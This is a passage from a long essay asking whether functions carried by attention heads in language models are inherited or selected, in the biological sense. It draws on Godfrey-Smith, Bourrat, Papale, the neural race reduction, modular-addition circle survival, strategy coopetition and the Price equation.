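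The turnover of heads has much in common with these cases. A function reappears in new heads because many elements work together, including the previous-token heads, the neurons, the training text and the error signal. On this account, it doesn't matter that no late head has an early head as its parent.

The first of two remaining difficulties is that a network has no obvious generations. Pythia 1B has the same 128 heads throughout training, but their functions change. One could treat each successive set of induction heads as a generation, but that would be a choice about how to describe the network, because nothing in it marks where one generation ends and the next begins.

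The other difficulty concerns variation. Without some restriction, the reconstitutor would include everything an organism needs, such as oxygen, so the proposal counts only elements that help to recreate differences between individuals. Oxygen doesn't explain why one lineage has a trait that another lacks, because all the animals in a population need it. Similarly, the pressure to predict repeated text acts on every language model, so it can't explain why one model's induction differs from another's.

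Heredity in this sense would require some peculiarity of one network to persist after other heads replace those that carried it. Tigges and colleagues report a possible example. The name-completion circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model doesn't use duplicate-token heads, whereas the circuits in larger models do. But the models differ in size, and size alone might repeatedly produce this difference, without any influence from the earlier heads. It would be fairer to compare two models of the same size, trained on the same text from different random weights.

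### Is the reconstitutor too broad?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the concept too liberal for two reasons. The first is that it is hard to predict how a population will evolve without knowing what passes from one generation to the next. When tall parents consistently have tall children, removing the tall parents will make the next generation shorter if the cause is genetic, but not if it is a good local diet. Similarly, knowing that a model still does induction after its heads have changed isn't enough to predict what would have happened if its early heads had been different.

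Its second objection relies on Lewontin's distinction between transformational and variational evolution. The average height in a school can rise because every pupil grows, which is transformational, or because short pupils leave and tall ones arrive, which is variational. Selection produces variational change, and mutation is an example of transformational change. The reconstitutor blurs this distinction because it counts a trait as inherited however it arose. Attention heads show why the distinction is useful. Gradient descent turned L9 H8 in OLMoE into a strong induction head by changing its weights, which is a transformational change because the head was not replaced by the offspring of a better one.

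A defender could reply that heredity is the recurrence of a trait, and that a line of descent is merely how biologists usually detect heredity. This gives up something that most people want from the word "inherit". Someone who accepts it can say that a model's late heads inherited induction, but may be unable to name anything they inherited it from. On the second point, a defender could separate the unit of heredity from the unit of selection, so that calling something a reconstitutor leaves open whether selection acts on it. This reply seems fair, though limited.

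### Traditions that do not depend on faithful copying

Students of culture face a similar choice. Songs, stories and techniques can last for centuries although people often remember and repeat them badly. Sperber's cultural attraction theory explains this largely by reconstruction. People treat what they hear or see as evidence and produce their own version, drawing on their knowledge, mental habits and circumstances. Because these are much the same in everyone, the versions tend to move towards the same few forms, called attractors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related view that culture involves no replication and memes are simply "attractor points".

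Suppose each person in a long line glances at the previous person's drawing and then draws it from memory. If the first drawing is a meaningless scribble, small errors will add up and the last version may look nothing like it. A five-pointed star will probably still be a star at the end, because someone who sees a star with one crooked arm recognises it as a star and draws a regular one instead of copying every detail.

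The theory allows for inheritance. Each person would probably have drawn something else if they had been shown a circle, so the earlier drawing still determines which attractor the next person moves towards. The theory attributes much of the drawing's detail, but not all of it, to something other than the previous drawing.

Gradient descent could pull heads towards a common function in a similar way. Induction would be the attractor, and different heads could reach it from different starting weights, as they did when Singh and colleagues trained single heads alone. But each person in the line sees the previous drawing of the star, whereas a late head is never given an early head's behaviour to copy. Early heads affect it only through the error and the layers they share. If the late head would become an induction head whatever the early heads did, the early heads don't even determine which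 attractor it reaches.

### Removing the early head during training

To test this, an experimenter could remove an early head during training and check whether the late head still forms. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model would be a reasonable subject because it is small and one of its name movers appears and disappears within the first tenth of training. The experimenter would restart training from a checkpoint before that head became a name mover, hold its output at zero for the rest of training, and track the heads that normally take up the function later.

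Ablating the early head in the finished model would come too late, as it does for the backup heads. Removal during training is only an origin test, so a second version of the experiment should apply the variation test. It would change what the early head does, for example by making it favour certain names, and check whether the late head acquires the same bias. The likely results depend on how the two heads are related:

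| Relation of the late head to the early one | Early head missing | Early head altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the function from it | fails to form, or forms differently | acquires the same alteration |
| Gets only general help from it | forms later, or not at all | keeps its usual form |
| Learns independently | forms as usual | keeps its usual form |
| Is held back by it | forms sooner or becomes stronger | may change in the opposite direction |

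The last row is a real possibility, as the earlier example of two units with a shared error suggests.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the early agreement circuit acts as a "scaffold" for the later one, but they did not test this. Their hypothesis could belong in either of the first two rows, depending on what "scaffold" means. The early circuit might help the later one form without determining its structure, as the poles around a house let builders reach the walls. Or it might shape the later circuit, as the wooden frame under a stone arch gives the arch its curve. Only the altered-head version of the experiment would distinguish these possibilities.

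The experiment would also need a control. Small changes early in training may affect which heads take up a function, so the late head could fail to appear for reasons unrelated to the missing head. The experimenter would have to remove other heads from the same layer in separate runs and repeat the procedure several times. They should also count every new name mover, not only the head that took up the function in the original run.

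Nobody appears to have published this test on heads that succeed one another in a language model. In the nearest experiment, Singh and colleagues imposed an attention pattern on one second-layer head of their small model throughout training and left the other heads active. The loss fell exponentially when this head attended perfectly to the correct label. It also did so when the head attended only to the *wrong* label, presumably because the network could learn to rule that label out. A head can therefore help a network learn even when its pattern is the reverse of the useful one. But the experiment supplied a pattern instead of removing one, and the loss curves measure how the whole network learns, so they don't show whether any other head took its function from the controlled head.

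## Do redundant heads compete in the way natural selection needs?

Redundant heads probably compete during training, but not over reproduction. They all learn from the same remaining error, so once one head has reduced it, the others have less to learn from. In the clearest cases of natural selection, individuals compete to reproduce, and one individual's offspring take places that another's could have filled. Even strong competition over error doesn't require any competition over reproduction.

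### Competing for resources and competing for places

Two oak saplings growing side by side compete for light. The one that starts slightly taller shades the other and gets more light, so the difference in height grows. That difference begins to matter to natural selection if the taller tree also produces more acorns that grow into trees, and if those trees tend to be tall too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Darwin regarded natural selection as the result of a struggle for existence, which favours variations that help their bearers survive and reproduce.

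Godfrey-Smith uses α for the degree to which individuals compete over reproduction. Suppose a cliff has ledges for 100 pairs of seabirds and every ledge is always full. If one pair raises an extra chick that later nests there, some other pair's chick can't, so α is high. On a new island with thousands of empty ledges, an extra chick doesn't keep any other pair's chick from nesting, so α is close to zero.

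α is one of five features that Godfrey-Smith uses to describe populations. The others are how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, how much individuals vary, how smoothly small changes in a trait affect fitness, and how far differences in reproduction depend on the individuals themselves rather than on luck. The clearest Darwinian populations score high on all of them, but a population can score low on some and still evolve.

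The biologist David Queller, reviewing Godfrey-Smith's book, applies α to genes. He treats each position on a chromosome as having its own population, so among $N$ organisms with two sets of chromosomes, the alleles at that position compete for $2N$ places. A copy that moves to another position joins a different population, so here too duplicated genes are related by copying but do not compete with each other. Backup heads are nearly the reverse, because they compete for something but none is a copy of another.

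Lewontin's example of two strains of bacteria in plentiful broth suggests that natural selection does not need a high α. Matthewson's *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2015) argues that reproductive competition is a core attribute of populations that can undergo natural selection in its fullest form. The two positions are compatible, because Matthewson's claim is about the clearest cases, and a feature of those need not be required in every case.

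If the members of a population didn't have to interact at all, any collection of things could count as one. Bacteria in two sealed flasks on different continents may divide at different rates, but treating them as one population adds nothing to describing each flask separately. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* therefore requires each member to affect the fitness of every other, though not necessarily by competing with it.

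Matthewson doesn't think competition is enough either, and adds an element based on the biologist Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability. Roughly, organisms are exchangeable if one could take another's place in the population. This would help explain why mussels and barnacles on the same rock are not a single Darwinian population, even though the young of each can keep out the young of the other.

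Backup heads might score fairly high on exchangeability, since they can partly take over from the primary heads. But heads have no offspring, so α does not apply to them, and it would be misleading to call it low, as it is for the birds on the empty island.

### The race between pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes the other kind of competition mathematically. It covers simplified networks in which signals travel from inputs to outputs along several pathways, and switches determine which pathways are active for each input. Apart from the switches, the pathways only multiply and add, so we can work out how they learn.

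Every pathway learns from an error. For pathway $p$, it is

$$\text{error}(p) = \Sigma^{yx}(p) - \sum_{j} W_j\,\Sigma^{x}(j,p)$$

The first term measures how well $p$'s input predicts the correct output. The second subtracts what all the pathways leading to that output, including $p$, already account for. $W_j$ is the product of the weights along pathway $j$, and $\Sigma^{x}(j,p)$ measures how closely the inputs of $j$ and $p$ are related when both pathways are active. If $\Sigma^{x}(j,p)$ is zero, $j$ can learn its task perfectly without taking anything away from $p$. Pathways therefore compete only to the extent that they handle the same cases. For attention heads, this suggests that two heads that could both complete a name would compete much more than a name mover and a head that tracks brackets.

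To update one weight in a pathway, gradient descent multiplies the error by the other weights along that pathway. Pathways that are already strong therefore learn faster. A pathway also learns faster if its input predicts the output well, or if it shares weights with many other pathways.

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the effect of sharing with a network that must connect every type of input to every type of output. It could use a separate pathway for each combination or send them all through one shared middle layer. With ten types of each, their equations imply that full sharing makes the middle layer learn 100 times faster and the outer layers ten times faster, for weights of the same size. The shared route therefore tends to learn the task before the separate pathways do. If training covers about 40% of the combinations, the shared route also lets the network handle the rest.

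Competition between pathways depends on the network starting with small weights. With large weights, the network can solve the task while barely changing its initial random connections, and no shared pathway emerges. Even with small weights, a pathway "wins" only in the sense that it contributes most to solving the task when there is no error left to reduce. The losing pathways can remain in the network, and the winner doesn't multiply.

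### How a small lead becomes a large one

In its simplest form, this kind of learning can produce a strong head and a weak spare. The following example is again made up for the purpose and does not come from the literature. Let each path $i$ have two weights in a row, $u_i$ and $v_i$, which start out equal. The path's strength is their product, $s_i = u_i v_i$. The strengths add up, the target is 1, and the loss is

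$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

If $k_i$ is the path's learning speed, gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = k_i\,v_i\Big(1 - \sum_j s_j\Big), \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = k_i\,u_i\Big(1 - \sum_j s_j\Big)$$

The two weights stay equal, so by the product rule

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 2k_i\,s_i\Big(1 - \sum_j s_j\Big)$$

Each path grows in proportion to its own strength and to the error that all the paths together have left.

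| Starting strengths | Learning speeds | Final strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | equal | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | second path half as fast | 0.93 and 0.07 |
| 0.04 and 0.01 | equal | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| 0 and 0.01 | equal | 0 and 1 |

In the earlier example, where each unit was a single number, the gap between the units stayed constant. Here, when both paths learn at the same speed, the ratio between them stays constant, so a gap of 0.01 grows to 0.33. If the second path learns half as fast, the ratio grows from 2:1 to nearly 14:1.

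As the last two rows show, this version fails the origin and variation tests like the earlier one, so nothing is copied. The example explains why a spare might be weak, but not why it would compensate for an ablation. Removing the strong path after training would reduce the output from 1 to 0.07.

The weak path never actually shrinks. It just stops growing when the error runs out, and it keeps its 0.07 indefinitely. To eliminate it, something has to take strength away. One common training technique, weight decay, does this by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. If $\lambda$ is the rate of decay, and it is the same for both paths, then

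$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 2s_i\Big[k_i\Big(1 - \sum_j s_j\Big) - \lambda\Big]$$

The faster path can hold steady once the error has fallen to $\lambda/k_1$. A path that learns half as fast needs twice that error, so it fades. This resembles competitive exclusion in ecology, where the species that can live on the least food eventually starves out the others. If both paths learn equally fast, they persist in their original ratio.

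### Which circles survive?

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared learning to competition between species. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The clock usually had 59 hours, so 50 + 20 = 11.

The network represents each number from 0 to 58 by a list of 128 adjustable numbers. One useful way to arrange the numbers is around a circle, though neighbours on the circle needn't be consecutive. The circle with frequency $k$ places the number $t$ at

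$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{59},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{59}\right)$$

There are 29 circles of this kind, and the random starting lists contain faint traces of all of them. By the end of training, typically three to five are strong and the rest have almost vanished.

A circle's initial strength is a good predictor of whether it survives. Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten sets of starting lists, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a circle's initial strength and how often it survived. They also changed one circle's initial strength directly, and it survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than the others, but rarely when they made it much weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that initial strength itself affects survival.

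Circles whose strength rose fastest, or fell most slowly, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used both initial strength and this early rate of change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But only three to five of the 29 circles survive, so always predicting failure would do at least about as well, with 83% to 90% accuracy, unless the classifier's data contained a higher proportion of survivors.

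More circles survived when the lists were longer, which Ding and colleagues compare to an ecosystem with more resources. Without weight decay, all the circles survived, and the network couldn't generalize to new sums. As the experimenters increased weight decay, gradually fewer circles survived. This fits the two-path example, in which competition for the error limits growth but only decay eliminates a path.

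The comparison with species works less well for the details of the learning process. Ding and colleagues first tried a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting species. With 29 circles, each circle's rate of change depended on 435 products of two strengths. This matched the data almost perfectly, but only because it had so many adjustable coefficients, and the trajectories that the experimenters calculated from it soon became unstable. They then left out the products and used

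$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of circle $i$. These simpler equations described the first 1,000 training steps well, even when the fitting method set most of the coefficients to zero. Some pairs of circles appeared to hinder each other and others to help.

The change of equation matters for heredity because it lets a circle appear without a parent. In the standard Lotka–Volterra equations, a species grows in proportion to its own numbers, so a species with no members can never appear. In the linear version, a circle with zero strength can start to grow. When Ding and colleagues erased all but one circle from the starting lists, the network still ended up with four after training. At least three of these must have formed without an earlier circle of the same frequency in the lists.

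Circles also depend on each other. In trained networks, one circle could not do the task alone, two still left a large error, and three were nearly enough. But a network retrained from only the two strongest circles worked with two, so the third is partly redundant, much like a backup head.

Ding and colleagues use "fitness" to mean a circle's chance of remaining, not its number of offspring. There is only ever one circle of each frequency, and training reduces a fixed list of 29 candidates to a few. The candidates compete, and some are more likely to remain than others, but none is descended from another.

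### Rivals that share parts

Competition can also occur between strategies that use some of the same heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained another small transformer with two layers of eight heads. As in the 2024 experiments, it received two labelled pictures and had to label a third. This time each of the 12,800 kinds of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either find the answer in the sequence or memorise the labels.

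To find out which strategy the network was using, the experimenters swapped the two labels in test sequences. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels, so it was looking them up. Later it gave the label it had learned, though it still relied on that label being somewhere in the sequence. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance gradually shifted towards memory.

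This shift took place almost entirely in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into networks from earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before, except those from the very start of training. The two strategies therefore competed for the first-layer heads but shared the second-layer ones.

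Because of this sharing, learning one strategy could make the competing strategy easier to learn. When the experimenters reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only looking them up could work, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer from the network that had ended up relying on memory. That layer might have kept something from the earlier look-up stage, so they also tried second layers from a network trained entirely on data where only memory helped. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training also enabled looking up. Earlier layers had not developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialized.

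Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and reproduce it in a toy model. Let $M_1$ be the error of the look-up strategy, which needs three parts $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $M_2$ the error of the memory strategy, which needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. Each part is a list of numbers. With $\gamma$ for the strength of the competition, the loss is

$$L = (M_1 + \mu)\,M_2 + \gamma\,\lVert a\rVert^2\,\lVert d\rVert^2$$

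Progress on $b$ and $c$ helps both strategies. The last term penalizes having $a$ and $d$ at the same time. Because of $\mu$, perfect looking up still leaves some loss, while perfect memory can leave none. Part $d$ has 160 numbers instead of the 20 in each of the others, so it takes longer to learn. In simulations the look-up strategy emerges first and then disappears as memory takes over. The competition is an assumption of this model, so the model can't show that real heads compete. But it did lead to a successful prediction that the faster strategy should last if $\mu$ is zero. The experimenters made looking up easier by using exactly the same picture in the context and the question, and the look-up strategy then persisted.

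This is probably the closest that networks come to competition for places. The first layer has only eight heads, and a head that attends to its own position is no longer available to attend to the previous one. But α concerns places that *offspring* fill. For a strategy to reproduce, heads already using it would have to cause other heads to adopt it and pass on some of their own peculiarities. The experiments don't show this, and gradient descent could change each head's role through the shared error alone. The strategies also aren't rival groups of heads, because the winning strategy keeps using the second-layer heads that served the other.

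### Growing larger and growing in number

The two-path example has an exact counterpart in evolutionary theory. Let $p_i = s_i/\sum_j s_j$ be path $i$'s share of the total strength. Then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad f_i = 2k_i\Big(1 - \sum_j s_j\Big)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the $f_i$, weighted by the paths' shares. This is the replicator equation, which describes how types with different rates of reproduction change in frequency. Types with above-average fitness $f_i$ become more common and the others become rarer.

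If the two paths learn at the same speed, they have the same $f_i$ and their shares never change. The first path ends up with 0.67 only because it started with two thirds of the total, so this case does not resemble selection. When the second path learns half as fast, the first path's share rises from 67% to 93%, as a fitter type's would.

The replicator equation applies to any quantities that grow in proportion to their own size, whether or not they are replicators. The more general Price equation doesn't require replicators either. If two savings accounts earn 4% and 2% interest, the first account's share of the total money will rise as the replicator equation predicts, even though no new accounts are created.

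The same distinction applies to a recent proposal to treat pruning, the removal of unneeded parts of a network, as a form of evolution. *Pruning as Evolution* (Shah and Khan, 2026) describes neurons, attention heads and other groups of weights as "populations", and the loss of a group as its extinction. Each group has a mass, $p_i$, that multiplies its weights. During training, gradient descent adjusts the weights, while a separate rule based on the replicator equation adjusts the masses.

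In their experiment, each population was a single neuron. The network had 768 of these and learned to recognize handwritten digits. Every mass started at 1, and a neuron's fitness was

$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\right| - \lambda p_i$$

which is high if changing the neuron's mass would strongly affect the loss. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a neuron whose influence makes predictions worse can score as well as one whose influence makes them better.

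No population died out during training, and all the masses were still at least 0.6 at the end. Shah and Khan then removed the neurons with the lowest masses themselves. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.5% when they removed 35% of the neurons, and to about 88% when they removed half. These figures come from a single training run with no comparison to random removal, so they don't show how well the masses identify unneeded neurons. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training follows the replicator equation, because Shah and Khan added that equation as an extra rule.

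A "population" that consists of one neuron can't gain or lose members. Its mass is more like the biomass of a plant species in a field, which can rise because there are more plants or because the existing ones have grown. The replicator equation treats both cases alike, but only reproduction creates new individuals that can differ slightly from their parents and pass the differences on to their own offspring. This is why accounts of Darwinian individuals, including the one in *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals*, require them to produce other entities of a similar kind.

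Growth and reproduction can be hard to tell apart in nature. When a quaking aspen sends up another stem, for example, people can disagree about whether the stem is a new individual or more of the same one. That question doesn't arise when a head's strength rises from 0.01 to 0.33, because no new head has appeared.

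## Can there be selection among parts that persist but do not reproduce?

Heads have no offspring, so they can't undergo natural selection on any account that requires reproduction. But several biologists and philosophers have dropped that requirement. They think selection can act on things that persist without reproducing, if differences between those things make some last longer than others.

The standard example offered for selection without reproduction is a beach. Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz, with some mica. When it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains hardly change and rivers carry them to the shore. Most beaches are therefore what remains of granite after the weaker minerals have broken down. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, takes this example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who in 1989 called it natural selection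 in the nonliving world. Van Valen accepted that evolution is less flexible without reproduction, but thought this was a separate question from whether selection occurs.

There is a good argument that things can undergo selection without reproducing. Suppose a drought kills many of the small-beaked finches on an island before the breeding season. The average beak is now larger, although no chick has hatched, and biologists would normally call that selection. The beach example seems to differ only in that nothing ever reproduces. Bourrat calls things that undergo only this kind of selection "survivors".

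### Groves, clades and the nitrogen cycle

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard applied the idea to living things, with the quaking aspen as one of his main examples. Papale (2020) describes the case in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*. An aspen can produce seeds, but a grove that keeps adding trunks instead can last for thousands of years. The largest may cover more than 100 acres. The shared roots feed the new trunks, which helps the grove take over ground before other species can. Bouchard concludes that an aspen can succeed in evolution by persisting, and that reproduction is only one of several ways for a lineage to last.

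Papale agrees that natural selection can change a grove, but argues that this requires reproduction. Selection can act on the trunks because they produce new trunks and can pass on their differences, as the plants that grow from a strawberry's runners do. Without this kind of reproduction, Bouchard's account can explain which things disappear first but not how new traits arise.

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle goes further, applying selection by survival to clades and to the whole Earth. A clade is an ancestral species and all its descendants, such as the birds. The Gaia hypothesis holds that life and its surroundings form one system, whose behaviour generally benefits life. Doolittle once objected, like other critics, that there is only one Earth and that it has no offspring. He now thinks persistence may be enough for selection. With Andrew Inkpen, he also developed a theory called "It's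 the song, not the singer", in which selection acts on processes. The modern nitrogen cycle is about 2.7 billion years old, although the species that carry out its steps have changed greatly. Induction outlasts particular heads in a similar way, and the cycle raises the same difficulty as the reconstitutor, because a function can recur without anyone being able to say what it came from.

Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, are sympathetic to Gaia but call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation". In its simplest form, the idea is only that things that survive have properties that let them survive. They think it becomes a real explanation when the surviving things also change over time, and that it makes no difference whether anyone calls the result Darwinian.

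Whether the explanation works is still disputed. Boyle (2025) presents simulations in which selection for persistence acts on patterns of interaction between life and its environment, even though these patterns do not replicate. If such selection occurs, we should be able to detect a strong correlation between what a pattern consists of and its effects on the climate. Boyle concedes that local natural selection will often favour organisms that eventually destabilise the larger system. Hermida finds that the case for selection on persistence alone still doesn't overcome the main objections from evolutionary biology. One of Hermida's tests is whether a helpful feature is an adaptation or merely a by-product. The nitrogen cycle, for instance, may help life on Earth to last only as a by-product of each microbe in it living on what another leaves behind.

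### Memory without parents

According to Papale, the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau found that reproduction has two effects on a population. It replaces the members that are lost, and it makes the next state of the population depend on which members did well in the last one. Charbonneau calls the second effect "memory". If something else could produce both effects, a population could evolve without any of its members reproducing.

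Charbonneau imagines a machine that makes bacteria. It exposes them to harsh conditions, records how well each type does, and uses those records to make the next batch. After many batches, the successful types are common and further improvements can build on them, although no bacterium has produced another.

Whether these bacteria lack parents depends on how the machine works. If it reads the DNA of the successful bacteria and builds new ones from that sequence, it does what the laboratory did for Herb and Alice, and each new bacterium has a parent in the sense of Godfrey-Smith's formal reproduction. If the machine already had a recipe for every type and only records how well each type does, the old bacteria determine how many of each type it makes but not what the new ones are like. The second version is the better example of selection without reproduction.

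Papale uses Charbonneau's idea to revise Lewontin's conditions. Natural selection in a minimal form needs only two things:

1. **Variation that affects fitness**, where fitness is an individual's capacity to maintain or increase the proportion of its type in the population.
2. **Memory**, meaning a correlation between successive states of the population.

These are enough to change how common existing types are. To build adaptations, a population generally also needs **regeneration**, the capacity to maintain or increase its size by any process that makes new members. The beach has the first two but not regeneration.

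Papale's most realistic example of regeneration without parents is the biologist Joan Roughgarden's model of animals and their microbes. Successful combinations of host and microbes contribute more hosts to one common pool and more microbes to another, and the next generation forms by combining random draws from the two. Helpful microbes become more common, although no combination has a definite parent. However, the hosts and microbes still reproduce, so only the combinations lack parents. Charbonneau's machine removes parents altogether, but nobody has built it.

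### From survivors to reproducers

Bourrat simulated a population without reproduction, then added reproduction in steps to test what selection can do at each stage. Each individual has a survival rate, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99, which is its chance of surviving each round.

The first model contains 5,000 individuals that never reproduce. By a short calculation, roughly 400 should remain after ten rounds, with an average survival rate of about 0.9, up from 0.5 at the start. Selection causes all of this large increase. But no individual has improved, and none can have a higher survival rate than the best one had at the start. The population then dies out.

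In the second model, one of the 5,000 individuals can produce offspring, but they inherit nothing from it. Their survival rates are random, and they cannot have offspring of their own. Bourrat gave this individual the best values the model allows, a survival rate of 0.99 and ten offspring per round. In a typical run, it died before round 300, and the whole population was extinct after about 700 rounds. If the offspring can't reproduce, then producing them only postpones extinction.

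In the third model, at most a fifth of offspring inherit the ability to reproduce, and they inherit nothing else. The population shrinks for about 15 rounds, recovers, and reaches its full size by about round 100. It can now last indefinitely, but it doesn't keep improving. The share of individuals with the top survival rate levels off at about 5%. A parent with a high survival rate lives longer and so has more offspring, but they are no more likely to survive than other offspring, so each generation loses the gains selection made in the one before.

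In the fourth model, offspring also inherit their parent's survival rate exactly. Individuals with the highest rate now take over the population within 150 rounds. Once nearly every individual has a useful trait, a further mutation is likely to arise in one that already has it, so improvements can accumulate.

Bourrat's last two models let heredity evolve. In the fifth, individuals that reproduce have a one in a thousand chance per round of a mutation in each of two traits. One trait is the largest share of offspring that can inherit the ability to reproduce, and the other is how faithfully offspring inherit their parent's own level of that ability. Each mutation is equally likely to raise or lower the trait by 0.01, but mutations that improve inheritance spread because they lead to more descendants that can reproduce. After about 104,000 rounds, more than 99.5% of the population can reproduce.

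The sixth model starts from such a population and lets the inheritance of survival rates improve in the same way. The average survival rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.575 in 130,000 rounds, then climbs rapidly to the maximum when inheritance becomes almost perfect. Bourrat concludes that faithful replicators can be a product of natural selection and need not be there from the start.

The models support this conclusion better than they support the power of persistence. Bourrat added the first individual that could reproduce by hand, and in the fifth model only individuals that already reproduce can mutate. The simulations therefore show how selection can turn poor heredity into good heredity, but not that persistence can produce heredity where there was none.

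### Can persistence build anything?

The philosopher Samir Okasha calls selection among things that do not reproduce "weak" and considers it uninteresting because it cannot lead to adaptations. The beach does contain adaptations in one sense, since the hardness of its quartz grains helps them last. But selection explains why the beach has so much quartz, not why quartz is hard, since it was just as hard inside the granite. By contrast, selection does help explain how eyes came to exist, because each improvement spread through a population before the next one arose.

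Bourrat largely accepts this as a practical matter, but denies that it makes weak selection a different process. If survivors could mutate, one of them might in principle acquire a series of helpful changes by luck, and this would be less improbable in a large population. Reproduction makes it more likely by producing more individuals in which the next change can occur. Suppose a second improvement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising in each individual that has the first. A lone survivor with the first improvement will probably never get the second, but if it has left a thousand descendants with the first, about one of them should. On this view, weak selection is the same process as ordinary natural selection but can achieve less.

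Godfrey-Smith objects that the extension is artificial. Bourrat takes this to mean that biologists developed the theory for things that reproduce, and replies that history shouldn't settle how general a theory can be. That is a fair reply to this version of the objection, since Newton's laws also cover things that Newton never considered. But Okasha's complaint is that the extended theory explains little, which could be true even if the extension is legitimate.

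In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) gives a better answer to Okasha, which drops the beach example and relies on things that change while they persist. It starts with Dawkins's example of a combination lock that has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and opens on a particular phrase. Trying one random combination per second would take about $10^{25}$ years on average. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, this single lock, which has no offspring, should open in about ten minutes, even in the worst case, where the letters have to come right in a fixed order.

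For this to work, according to Arthur, three things must be true:

1. The features of the thing vary randomly over time.
2. Some states last longer than others.
3. The variation is not so fast that it destroys earlier gains.

The third condition serves the same function as heredity in Lewontin's account. If wheels with the right letter slipped too often, the search would be no better than guessing. The beach fails the first condition, because weathering creates no new kinds of grain. Arthur compares the beach to a series of ever finer sieves, which leaves the same grains as the finest sieve would leave on its own.

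Arthur treats natural selection as one form of a more general process, cumulative selection. He doesn't claim that the lock evolves by natural selection, and he is willing to reserve the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce. His argument shows that adaptation needs neither offspring nor a population. It is less informative about selection *among* parts, because a wheel that shows the wrong letter turns again instead of disappearing.

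### Counting a head as its own descendant

The mathematics of selection seems to offer another way to include things that persist without reproducing. Papale reports that Bourrat has proposed that a measure of heredity should cover individuals that survive from one period to the next as well as those that have offspring. In effect, a survivor then counts as its own descendant. We can apply this to heads with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in any collection.

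Let $q_i$ be the share of the collection that belongs to item $i$, and $z_i$ the value of its trait. After some change, the share is $q_i' = w_i q_i$, where $w_i$ is the item's growth factor relative to the average, so the average of the $w_i$ is 1. The trait may have changed too, to $z_i'$. The change in the average trait is then

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

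The first sum is the covariance of growth and trait, and the second is the average change in the trait itself, weighted by growth:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Biologists usually read the covariance term as the effect of selection. The other term covers everything that makes descendants differ from their ancestors, such as mutation.

Now take two heads that each supply half of some output. During a stretch of training, the first head's share grows by a factor of 1.4 and the second's shrinks by a factor of 0.6. Only the first has a certain trait, such as attending to names, and neither head changes in this respect. (These numbers are invented.)

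| | First head | Second head | Average trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Growth factor | 1.4 | 0.6 | |
| Share after | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Trait | 1 | 0 | |

The trait's share rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Because neither head's trait changes, the second term is zero, and the whole rise is in the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = (0.5 \times 1.4 \times 1) + (0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0) - (1 \times 0.5) = 0.2$$

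In biological terms, this would be pure selection with perfect heredity. The heredity is perfect only because each head resembles itself, as a brick does from one day to the next.

The equation contains only shares, so the same change in shares gives the same result whether the number of things falls, rises or stays constant. If a pile of 100 quartz grains and 100 feldspar grains weathers until 98 and 42 remain, quartz makes up 70% of what is left, and the relative growth factors are again 1.4 and 0.6. The factors are also the same if two strains of bacteria start with 100 cells each and grow to 280 and 120. The number of grains fell and the number of bacteria rose, while the number of heads stayed at two.

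Even the division into two terms depends on how we count. Suppose we count each head as one individual, whatever its strength. Both heads are still there at the end, so both have a growth factor of 1 and the covariance is zero. Let the trait now be how strongly a head writes names, compared with its initial strength. This rises from 1 to 1.4 for the first head and stays at 0 for the second. The average again rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the entire rise is now in the second term, so the event that counted entirely as selection before no longer counts as selection at all.

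A bacterial strain that has gone from 100 cells to 280 has more members because its births have outnumbered its deaths, but a head that writes 1.4 times as strongly is still one head. If we choose to treat the head's strength as a number of individuals, the selection we find comes from that choice. The same is true of the growth law for competing paths, which treats a path's strength as if it were the size of a population.

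### One law for learning and natural selection

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a formula from the Price equation that covers both natural selection and the methods that train neural networks:

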